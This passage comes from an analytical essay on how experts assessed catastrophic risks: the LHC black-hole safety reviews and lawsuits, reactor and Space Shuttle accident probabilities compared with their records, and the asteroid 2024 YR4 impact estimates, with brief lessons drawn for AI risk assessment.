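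An error in Giddings and Mangano's growth rate would tend to weaken one of the two arguments while strengthening the other. If black holes grow faster than calculated, the Earth is in more danger, but the white dwarfs should have vanished even sooner. If black holes grow more slowly, the white dwarfs are weaker evidence, but the Earth has more time. Giddings and Mangano added a margin of safety by assuming the fastest growth they could justify in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

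The argument could still fail if something affected the Earth and a white dwarf differently. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga looked for such a difference and posted a critique seven weeks after Giddings and Mangano's paper came out (Plaga (2008), *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders*). In one alternative model, a black hole might release the energy of 12 megatons of TNT every second, devastating the area around the collider without harming white dwarfs in the same way. Plaga also objected that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size for black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf.

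Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection within 19 days, saying among other things that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, physicists who had devised the alternative model, later co-wrote a paper arguing that the LHC was safe. Plaga rejected the criticisms and maintained that there was a "residual catastrophic risk". As of late 2009, Johnson could find no reply from CERN to the objection about size.

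### Who reviewed whom

Five of the six members of the 2003 study group came from outside CERN. The LHC Safety Assessment Group, which CERN's management set up in 2007, had much closer ties to CERN. Its published report lists four of its five authors in CERN's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at the Russian Academy of Sciences. According to Johnson, an earlier version had listed Tkachev at CERN too. One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the technical paper the group relied on with Giddings, who worked in California but had already been granted a visiting post at CERN that he took up in 2009.

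The president of CERN's Council, the body through which its member states govern it, then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names a panel of five: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. In a press release five days before the planned start, CERN (2008) described the committee as 20 independent external scientists and said they had unanimously endorsed the panel's findings. Journals also peer-reviewed both papers.

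| | 2003 study group | 2008 assessment group | Policy committee's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By CERN's director-general | By CERN's management | From CERN's advisory committee, at the request of the Council's president |
| Pay | Five of six worked elsewhere | Four of five worked for CERN | All came from outside CERN |
| Stake in the result | Members of a field centred on CERN | Their employer's main project; one assessed his own paper | Advisers on CERN's research programme |
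| Access to evidence | Good | Good | Good; saw both papers before the public did |
| Publication | Published by CERN | Published in a journal | Published after the review |

None of the three groups does well on how its reviewers were chosen, because CERN or its advisers picked all of them. All three groups reported that the LHC was safe, so we don't know whether CERN would have published a different conclusion.

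Access was much less of a problem for reviewers of the collider than it is for outside reviewers of an AI model, who depend on the company for it. The evidence consisted of physical theory and observations of cosmic rays and stars, which any specialist could check. The difficulty was that critics had less than three months to examine the Giddings and Mangano paper before the collider started, because CERN kept it from the wider scientific community until the policy committee had finished with it.

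The assessment group was the least independent of the three but had the best argument. The 2003 group was more independent, but its argument about black holes relied on a single untested effect. A reader who ranked the reports by independence alone would therefore have put the weaker argument first, though one case can't show that independence is worthless.

The external panel did not make the claims more cautious either. Giddings and Mangano had concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Johnson points out that the policy committee went further and called their work "proof". By September, although the evidence had not changed since the first of these statements, CERN's director-general, Robert Aymar, was calling any suggestion of risk "pure fiction".

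### No probabilities, and a "foregone conclusion"

None of these reports gave a probability of disaster. Johnson thinks physicists had learned from Brookhaven, where published bounds let critics multiply a small probability by the world's population. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told the *New Yorker* that CERN's staff had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small. His reason was that quantum mechanics gives almost anything a tiny chance of happening, even a pen falling through a table, and the public would misunderstand this. But the LHC's critics were all worried that physicists might have misunderstood black holes, rather than about quantum events like these.

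Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that a suitable white dwarf would have survived was 10⁻⁴⁰. This is easy to misread as the chance that the LHC is dangerous, which also depends on whether the reasoning about white dwarfs is right.

John Ellis, a CERN theorist in the assessment group, made the most damaging remark about the reviews when he told Cartlidge (2010, *Law and the end of the world*) that they had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He explained that each new speculation about accelerators is interesting to work through, but the answer "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument". He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

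Johnson takes the remark as apparent confirmation that the research was aimed at a particular result. Ellis seems to have meant only that the evidence had settled the matter. Still, a reviewer who is already sure of the answer may stop looking too early. The cosmic-ray argument in its simple form did not cover neutral black holes, and Giddings and Mangano spent nine months repairing it.

### The lawsuits

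Several people tried to get a court to examine the question. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the Brookhaven controversy, and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii. They argued that American law required an environmental impact statement before the government could take part in the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor took the case seriously, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but ruled that American funding and participation did not give the court jurisdiction.

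Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) quotes the ruling. The judges could not attribute "the alleged injury, destruction of the Earth" to the US government's failure to produce a document, because the United States was only an observer on CERN's Council. They also held that Wagner had no standing to sue, because "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury.

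The European cases got no further. A Swiss court dismissed one because CERN's treaties with its host countries make it immune from legal process. In Germany, plaintiffs tried to force their government to use its membership of CERN to stop the LHC from running at full power. They lost, and in early 2009 an appeal was before the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. When Cartlidge wrote in February 2010, no court had ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

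American judges have sometimes been willing to act on a small chance of death. In a 1946 case about a coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto a railway, an appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The main obstacle in the LHC cases was that CERN is not subject to the national courts of the countries where it operates. Its treaties require it to offer arbitration or something similar, but as of 2009 nobody seems to have asked for it.

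### Judging the reviewers instead of the physics

Suppose a court had heard the case. Ellis himself doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow the Giddings and Mangano paper, so a judge would have had no chance. Johnson's answer is that non-experts should examine how the experts reached their conclusion. They can ask:

- whether the theory behind the safety case is well established or still in dispute;
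- how much room the analysis leaves for mistakes and for choices between assumptions;
- whether the reviewers would lose money, work or standing if they found a danger;
- whether their institution discourages dissent;
- whether they reason about risk in the same way when their own work is not at stake.

CERN does badly on most of these. Theorists were still arguing about small black holes. The safety case was long and needed many judgements, such as the minimum size that Plaga questioned. The LHC cost €6.3 billion, and particle physicists remembered that many of them had lost their jobs in 1993, when the US Congress cancelled an even larger collider after spending $2 billion on it. The atmosphere also made it awkward to speak up. In a talk to colleagues, Ellis offered "to provide the ammunition" for persuading the public and called the LHC's opponents "nuts".

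A failure in 2007 also showed that LHC reviewers could miss simple things. A magnet unit built by the American laboratory Fermilab blew apart during a test. In four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002, reviewers had overlooked what Fermilab's director called "some very simple balance of forces". These reviews covered engineering rather than black-hole physics, but they concerned the same machine, and the mistake was in much easier physics.

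For the last question, Johnson compares two passages by the physicist Lisa Randall. On finance, Randall warns that experts have conflicts of interest and that unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough harm. On the LHC, Randall is content to rely on the experts, and admits to not quite knowing how to reconcile the two positions. The comparison is less telling than it looks, because banks had no evidence comparable to the billion-year-old white dwarfs that physicists could check their models against.

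Physicists had two replies to all this. The first was that collisions like the LHC's already happen in nature. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth, against about 10¹⁷ collisions planned for each of the machine's two main detectors. That is equivalent to roughly 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth alone, and 10³¹ across the visible universe. Engelen repeated the first figure in CERN's press release and added that "the planet still exists". But Giddings and Mangano had shown that this argument doesn't work for neutral black holes. The report by Ellis and colleagues explains the difference in speed, but the press release doesn't.

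The second reply was that only specialists can check the work. Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who also worked on an LHC experiment, told Cartlidge that trials can give too much weight to arguments the science does not support, and that judges would need to understand the science fully. Ellis could not see how a court could avoid asking whether the physics was right. James Gillies, CERN's head of communications, pointed to the peer review, the external committee and oversight by its 20 member states.

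Lincoln and Ellis are right that Johnson's questions can't settle whether the LHC was safe. A judge could notice that nobody had answered Plaga's second objection, but would not know whether it deserved an answer. The questions would also have raised the same suspicions about Giddings and Mangano whether their calculation was right or wrong, and nobody has tested whether the questions identify assessments that later prove faulty. They seem more useful for deciding how much checking to demand. At CERN they would have supported a modest request to pay a few specialists with no tie to the laboratory to look for flaws in Giddings and Mangano's paper before the machine started. Kent had wanted disinterested experts involved even earlier, before construction. Johnson thinks the same questions would work for nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence.

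Finding such specialists would have been hard. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and most of the others know them. But there are also physicists in neighbouring fields, such as Plaga. He thanked 't Hooft, a member of the policy committee's panel, for critical comments on a draft.

### What the critics changed

Every official review from 1999 to 2008 concluded that the collider was safe, but the support for that conclusion became much better. Specialists who were not trying to stop the LHC raised the decisive problems. Giddings discovered that it might make black holes and later helped show that they would be harmless. Unruh raised the doubt about black hole evaporation in a paper that did not mention the LHC's safety.

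Outside critics contributed differently, by making the question too public to ignore. CERN's management set up the 2008 group after inquiries from journalists and citizens, and Giddings said he worked on the problem because of the questions his earlier paper had prompted. Without that pressure, CERN might well have started the LHC relying mainly on the argument that any black holes would evaporate.

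The reviews' conclusion survived the loss of two supporting arguments. This may be because it is true or because its defenders were unwilling to give it up, and the reviews alone can't show which. Giddings and Mangano published results that were inconvenient for CERN, which counts in their favour. These included the finding that the Earth's survival was not enough to show that the collider was safe, and black-hole growth times of only tens of thousands of years.

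### What safe running can test

In August 2008 Ellis told his colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks everyone would know that the assessment group was right. He was wrong to expect proof that soon, at least for slowly growing black holes. If it would take at least tens of thousands of years for one to threaten the Earth, a few years without incident are almost no evidence that none is growing.

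The LHC's safe operation is evidence against faster disasters. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who campaigned against the LHC, had calculated that the world might end a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC reached 13 TeV, close to its design energy, in 2015, and that deadline has long passed. No energy release close to Plaga's 12 megatons per second has occurred near Geneva either. Plaga had asked CERN to raise the energy in steps so that any problem could be detected early. CERN did so, going from 2.36 TeV in 2009 to 7, 8 and then 13, but mainly because an electrical fault had wrecked part of the machine nine days after it started.

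Measurements made while a collider runs can be much better evidence about its safety than the fact that it has done no harm. Brookhaven's collider gave physicists data on strangelets that the 1999 panel had lacked. It later collided copper, which is close to the lunar iron that the panel had treated as a stand-in for gold. Ellis and colleagues report that one model, in which particles emerge from a hot source, predicted the mix of particles from both copper and gold collisions. Strangelets would be very unlikely to form in such heat. The particles' speeds also varied at least as widely as the panel had assumed, so some strangelets, if they existed, should have been slow enough to survive on the Moon. These data test assumptions that the panel could only defend as reasonable, although applying them to strangelets still requires an inference from known particles to one that nobody has seen.

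Each increase in collider energy reopens part of the safety question, because heavier black holes are harder to stop and fewer cosmic rays are energetic enough to make them. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) reworked the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC. It recalculated how many black holes the collider would make and how many the Earth would trap, added new ways for black holes to form in space, and ruled out stable charged black holes.

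## Official accident probabilities tested by reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nuclear meltdowns and Space Shuttle losses have happened, unlike the feared collider disasters, so we can compare their official probabilities with how often they occurred.

### Event trees and fault trees

Nobody can estimate the chance of a first meltdown by counting meltdowns. Engineers instead break the accident into smaller failures that are common enough to count. An event tree starts with one failure and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor. Emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, which melts the core. The containment building fails to hold in the radioactivity one time in 10. The chance of a major release in any year is:

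1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million

A fault tree works backwards from one of these failures to its causes. Suppose emergency cooling fails only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump fails one time in 10. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 100, which is the figure in the event tree. But if both pumps also depend on a power supply that fails one time in 20, cooling fails about six times in 100, which makes a major release about six times as likely.

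An earthquake could break the pipe, stop the pumps and crack the building all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If an earthquake that strong came once in 100,000 years, it would add ten in a million to the yearly risk, ten times the event tree's original total.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the chance of a disastrous reactor accident. They put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

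In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study that used event trees and fault trees to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people, and the study cost roughly $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project in 1975. The NRC's history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), acknowledges that some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

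The NRC's finished *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors expected by 1980. Rasmussen's team expected most melts to kill nobody. The executive summary estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as rarely as meteorites would. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later deaths from cancer. The team acknowledged that they could not prove they had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total risk.

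After heavy criticism and a request from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed seven scientists to review the study under the physicist Harold Lewis. One of the seven took a senior research post at the NRC the month before they reported, although Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Some faults made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, Rasmussen's team gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other faults, including poor treatment of common-cause failures, made reactors look safer. Lewis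 and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the risk. They called the study "inscrutable" and said that this had made peer review very difficult.

The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. In a policy statement to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. But they supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing accidents or designs.

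On 26 February 1979, NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie defended the agency's approach to safety before a House subcommittee. The summary of *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979) cites the safety record of American commercial reactors, which then had about 440 reactor-years of operation. This record was weak evidence that the risk of a core melt was as low as 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 500, there would have been a 41% chance of no core melt in that time.

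On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a transient, a disturbance that forces a reactor to shut down. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified transients, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding.

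### Which meltdowns to count

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, counts three core-melt accidents in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. It counts Fukushima once because the melting of three reactor cores there had one initial cause. The table compares the accident rates from several ways of counting with the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000.

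| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the study's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted cores | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents in the early years | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents other than Chernobyl | 2 | 15,080 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 |
| Accidents from risks known to analysts | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

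The last row is the most favourable to the study, but it isn't a fair test, because an estimate of total risk should include accidents that analysts fail to foresee. Benjamin and colleagues exclude Three Mile Island from the row because the study had not allowed for inadequate control-room instruments, and Chernobyl because existing risk analyses did not cover the kind of errors its operators made.

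A better reason to leave out Chernobyl is that the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that used graphite. The fourth row still slightly understates the accident rate, because its reactor-years include other reactors of Chernobyl's type. The figure for the early years overstates the rate, because the period ends soon after the second accident.

Three accidents is also a small sample. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, as the study estimated, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would be about 4%. A standard 95% range for the true rate runs from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000, which just includes the study's figure. The record suggests that the study was too optimistic but doesn't prove it. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry reply to Lewis, had argued that the study was probably too pessimistic,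 and that if it was too optimistic, the error was a factor of less than four. The simple count of accidents now gives a rate about four times the study's estimate.

This evidence tests only the estimated chance of a core melt. The study's worst case was an accident that would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards. It put the probability at about one in a billion per reactor per year, which is too low for any realistic amount of operating experience to test.

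### The Shuttle and the 1 in 100,000

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission of inquiry and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's odds, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

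A safety officer had used past launches to estimate the risk of rocket failure. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

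The Shuttle made 135 flights, and NASA lost a second orbiter, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under management's estimate and 39% under the engineers'. Two accidents were enough to decide between these estimates because the estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, whereas three meltdowns were too few to show whether the reactor estimate was off by a factor of four.

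NASA later used its final risk model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights and then dropped in steps, mainly after the two disasters. Benjamin and colleagues give the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. By these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk of the early flights by a factor of about ten.

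The recalculated figures may be too high. At the odds in the newspaper report, the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, so either NASA was lucky or the model exaggerates the early danger.

The Shuttle's programme manager told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time". But Benjamin and colleagues list a 1983 estimate of about 1 in 35 by an outside analyst who made more use of failure data. That estimate is within a factor of two of the final record of 1 in 68.

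### Why the estimates were too low

Analysts had missed some of the causes of the reactor accidents, but they knew about the causes of both Shuttle disasters. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. NASA had underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had survived them.

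Feynman describes how this happened with the Shuttle's O-rings. Hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius on an earlier flight, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep. Officials called this a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

Safeguards that might look independent in an event tree can fail together from a common cause, as they did at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out backup power at several reactors. Human error is also hard to model. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says plant risk studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

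Institutional pressure also affected which analyses NASA carried out. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper in NASA's archive, says that early risk estimates for the Moon programme were disturbingly high, and that NASA discontinued the work to avoid public concern and then avoided such analysis when designing the Shuttle. Feynman suggested that management might have quoted 1 in 100,000 to protect NASA's funding, or might sincerely have believed it because managers and engineers communicated so badly.

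Outside reviewers did not always catch such problems. In 1996, seven years before Columbia was lost, the GAO (the US Congress's auditor) reported that NASA had created an environment in which risk information could flow freely. The GAO relied largely on interviews and a survey of NASA's own staff.

### What the analysis got right

This kind of analysis found real weaknesses even when its totals were wrong. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks and human error before Three Mile Island. A ranking of dangers can also be more reliable than the total, because the order stays the same if every figure is five times too low. A ranking can still mislead if it leaves out a major danger, as the Reactor Safety Study may have done with fire.

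The Shuttle case also supports this defence. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. If the real risk was 1 in 10, that analysis would have given about 1 in 50, which is far too low but still 2,000 times management's figure.

Practice improved after the accidents. The NRC revised its policy on how environmental reviews should treat severe accidents. In its successor to the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC published whole distributions instead of relying on single figures, and advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year. A committee of outside experts began reviewing that study in 1989. After Challenger, a National Academies committee proposed that NASA express the Shuttle's risk as a curve whose width showed the uncertainty. NASA began producing formal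 risk analyses of the Shuttle, but its 1998 estimate of 1 in 234 was still more optimistic than the Shuttle's eventual record.

### From repeated operation to a first catastrophe

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a safety margin to calculated risks to cover whatever analysts have missed or underrated. For several rockets, they divide the early risk by the part that came from known causes. The ratio was about 1 for the American Delta, which used proven technology, and about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a hurry. New systems are especially dangerous. Across 15 families of launch vehicles, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with a long-run average of about 7% for all 19 families in their data. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) explain that risk analyses usually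 model a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults.

A company with a new AI system therefore has good reason to expect its calculated risk to be too low. But it can't simply apply these ratios to AI, because they come from famous failures, which may overstate the usual error, and from systems whose parts engineers could test and count. An event tree for an AI catastrophe would have to rely on expert judgement for many of its branches, and multiplying the result by ten would not correct a judgement as mistaken as that of the Shuttle's management, whose figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

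Near misses can provide evidence before a first catastrophe. In 1982 the NRC published a study of 19,400 event reports from American reactors between 1969 and 1979. Analysts identified 169 possible precursors of severe accidents, 52 of them significant, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* recounts. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The fire happened four years before the Three Mile Island meltdown, so analysts doing a similar study in the mid-1970s could have treated it as a warning. AI developers could collect incidents in the same way, but they would have to avoid the mistake of NASA officials, who treated each narrow escape with the O-rings as evidence that the next flight would be safe.

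## How asteroid impact probabilities are computed and announced

Astronomers who calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth have an easier job than reactor and Shuttle analysts, who had to imagine every way a machine might fail and missed some. Gravity explains almost all of an asteroid's motion, so the impact probability mostly reflects uncertainty about where the asteroid is and how fast it is moving.

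### From a blurred orbit to a percentage

A telescope image shows an asteroid's direction in the sky at one moment, but not its distance. Astronomers combine several images taken over hours or weeks and look for an orbit that fits them all. Six numbers describe an orbit, including its size, shape and tilt. Every measurement has a small error, so a range of orbits fits the data. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) describes this range as a six-dimensional volume with blurred edges.

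The classic method is to draw a large sample of orbits from the range that fits the observations. As *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014) explains, each orbit represents a "virtual asteroid", which a computer follows into the future to see whether it hits the Earth. If 10 out of 1,000 equally likely virtual asteroids hit, the impact probability is 1%.

An asteroid will either hit Earth or miss it, so a 1% impact probability describes what astronomers know about its course. Rumpf and Lewis (2015), in *The Global Impact Distribution of Near-Earth Objects*, call impact probabilities a "man-made component" that has little to do with natural processes. Nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic, and more observations can remove it.

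### Why the estimate often rises before it collapses

Suppose astronomers' best guess is that an asteroid will miss the centre of the Earth by 100,000 km. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, and the possible errors in their guess follow a bell curve along a line through it. The table shows the chance of a hit as new observations reduce the standard deviation, which measures the width of the curve, if the best guess stays the same.

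| Standard deviation | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 400,000 km | 1.2% |
| 200,000 km | 2.2% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 0.008% |

At first the possible positions are spread so thinly that few of them fall on the Earth. As the curve showing these positions narrows, it also gets taller, and a larger share of them falls on the Earth. Once the standard deviation drops below 100,000 km, the Earth is in the tail of the curve and the chance of impact falls quickly. In practice the best guess of the asteroid's position also moves. If the asteroid were going to hit, the best guess would move towards the Earth and the chance would rise to 100%.

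Calibration limits how many estimates can rise far. If 6,200 asteroids each start with a calibrated 0.05% chance of hitting Earth, about three of them will hit. If 100 of the 6,200 later reach 3.1%, those 100 account for all three hits. So no more than about one in 62 asteroids that start at 0.05% can reach 3.1%.

### Three calculations from the same data

Observatories send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. Three systems then calculate impact probabilities separately: Sentry at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Aegis at the European Space Agency (ESA), and NEODyS in Italy. Because the measurements are public, others can repeat the calculations. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA commissioned, reports that Japan's space agency did this for 2024 YR4 and got similar but slightly lower results.

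An early false alarm showed why a second calculation is useful. In March 1998 Brian Marsden, the Minor Planet Center's director, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. Within about a day, astronomers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated that the chance was practically zero, and photographs from 1990 confirmed that the asteroid would miss by a wide margin. D'Abramo notes that Marsden's first calculations were wrong even on the data available at the time, so another team with the same data could have caught the error before newspapers printed it. The International Astronomical Union later offered astronomers a technical review of their impact predictions before they announced any.

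The three centres now check notable results with each other before posting them, and they use the Palermo scale to decide which results are notable. The scale compares the asteroid's risk with the background risk, which is the chance that any asteroid at least as large will hit before the possible impact date. A score of 0 means the two risks are equal, and −2 means the asteroid's risk is a hundredth of the background risk. Scores above −2 prompted the check for 2024 YR4.

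Comparing the three results can reveal mistakes in software or judgement, but not errors in the observations they share. Astronomers rely on several telescopes to catch those errors. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers coordinated to avoid duplication but kept some overlap, so that no result depended on a single station.

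Governments and space agencies also agreed in advance when to warn of an impact. Under criteria from 2017, the International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, must warn of any predicted impact with a probability above 1% if the asteroid is more than 10 metres wide. A separate group of space agencies considers planning a mission when the probability exceeds 1%, the asteroid is wider than 50 metres and the impact is less than 50 years away. The second rule is only guidance, so the agencies can decide that it is too early to act even after a warning has gone out.

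### The Torino scale

The public sees a simpler number, the asteroid's rating on the Torino scale. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised the scale, which combines the chance of impact with the likely damage. Its levels run from 0 to 10, according to Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test*.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The asteroid will miss or burn up |
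| 1 | An impact is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | A fairly close pass, with an impact very unlikely |
| 3 | At least a 1% chance of local destruction |
| 4 | At least a 1% chance of regional destruction |
| 5–7 | A credible threat of regional to global devastation |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with damage increasing at each level |

Asteroids reach level 1 on the Torino scale two or three times a year. Before 2024 only two had gone higher, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper about a search for that asteroid in old images. Apophis, which is more than 300 metres wide, was at level 4 for part of a week in 2004, and 2004 VD17 was at level 2 for three months in 2006.

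A single hazard level is easy to report, but it can hide large differences in probability. An asteroid that threatens local destruction stays at level 3 whether its chance of impact is 2% or 20%. Small differences in probability can also change an asteroid's level. The first three estimates of 2024 YR4's chance of impact were within 20% of each other, yet the two European systems put it at level 1 and NASA put it at level 0.

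### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area. All three systems calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery |
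| 21 January 2025 | NASA 0.5%, ESA 0.99%, NEODyS 0.89% | The centres arranged to compare results |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | All three centres put it at level 3 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The warning network issued its first notification outside an exercise |
| 18 February | NASA 3.1%, ESA 2.8%, NEODyS 2.3% | Peak |
| 20 February | Well below 1% | New observations had ruled out most impacts |
| 24–25 February | NASA 0.004%, ESA 0.001% | All-clear |

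In his slides *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (4 February 2025), Davide Farnocchia, who did much of NASA's calculation, describes how the centres reached agreement. On 22 and 23 January, he and his European counterparts compared how much weight they gave each observation and which ones they threw out. They decided that minor differences were acceptable, but that all three centres' impact probabilities should cross 1% at the same time.

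This prevented a public dispute between agencies over whether there was an alert. It also made the threshold less automatic than the written rule suggested, because ESA's estimate had been just below 1% six days before any agency's estimate crossed it. If ESA had been working alone, it might have issued an alert sooner, though a few days hardly mattered for a possible impact almost eight years away.

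NASA's estimate may have been slightly too low at that point. In mid-January, Farnocchia's simulations had given a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%. That implied a chance of impact of at least 0.7% (70% of 1%), because at least 1% of asteroids whose estimates pass 1% should hit. NASA published a figure of about 0.5% on 21 January, so the European figures were closer to what NASA's own simulations implied.

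Forecasts of this kind helped officials decide whether to wait. On 4 February Farnocchia expected the probability to fall below 0.1%, but warned that it could exceed 20% in the worst case. The asteroid would remain observable until at least early April. The space agencies' mission group met on 5 February and judged it premature to recommend a mission. If the probability had still been high when the asteroid faded from view, the agencies would have had to start planning one with little hope of better data until 2028.

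Astronomers also searched old images for the asteroid, because a single sighting could have settled whether it would hit the Earth. Four frames from September 2016 covered the place where it would have been if it were on course to hit in 2032. Several people searched the frames independently and found nothing, but according to Micheli and colleagues, the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to show up. The frames did not meet the Minor Planet Center's written standard for counting an absence as evidence, so astronomers did not use them to rule out an impact.

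New measurements brought the probability down. After the full Moon in mid-February, observers used some of the world's largest telescopes. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the estimate the day after its peak. In all, 63 stations reported 504 observations in less than six months.

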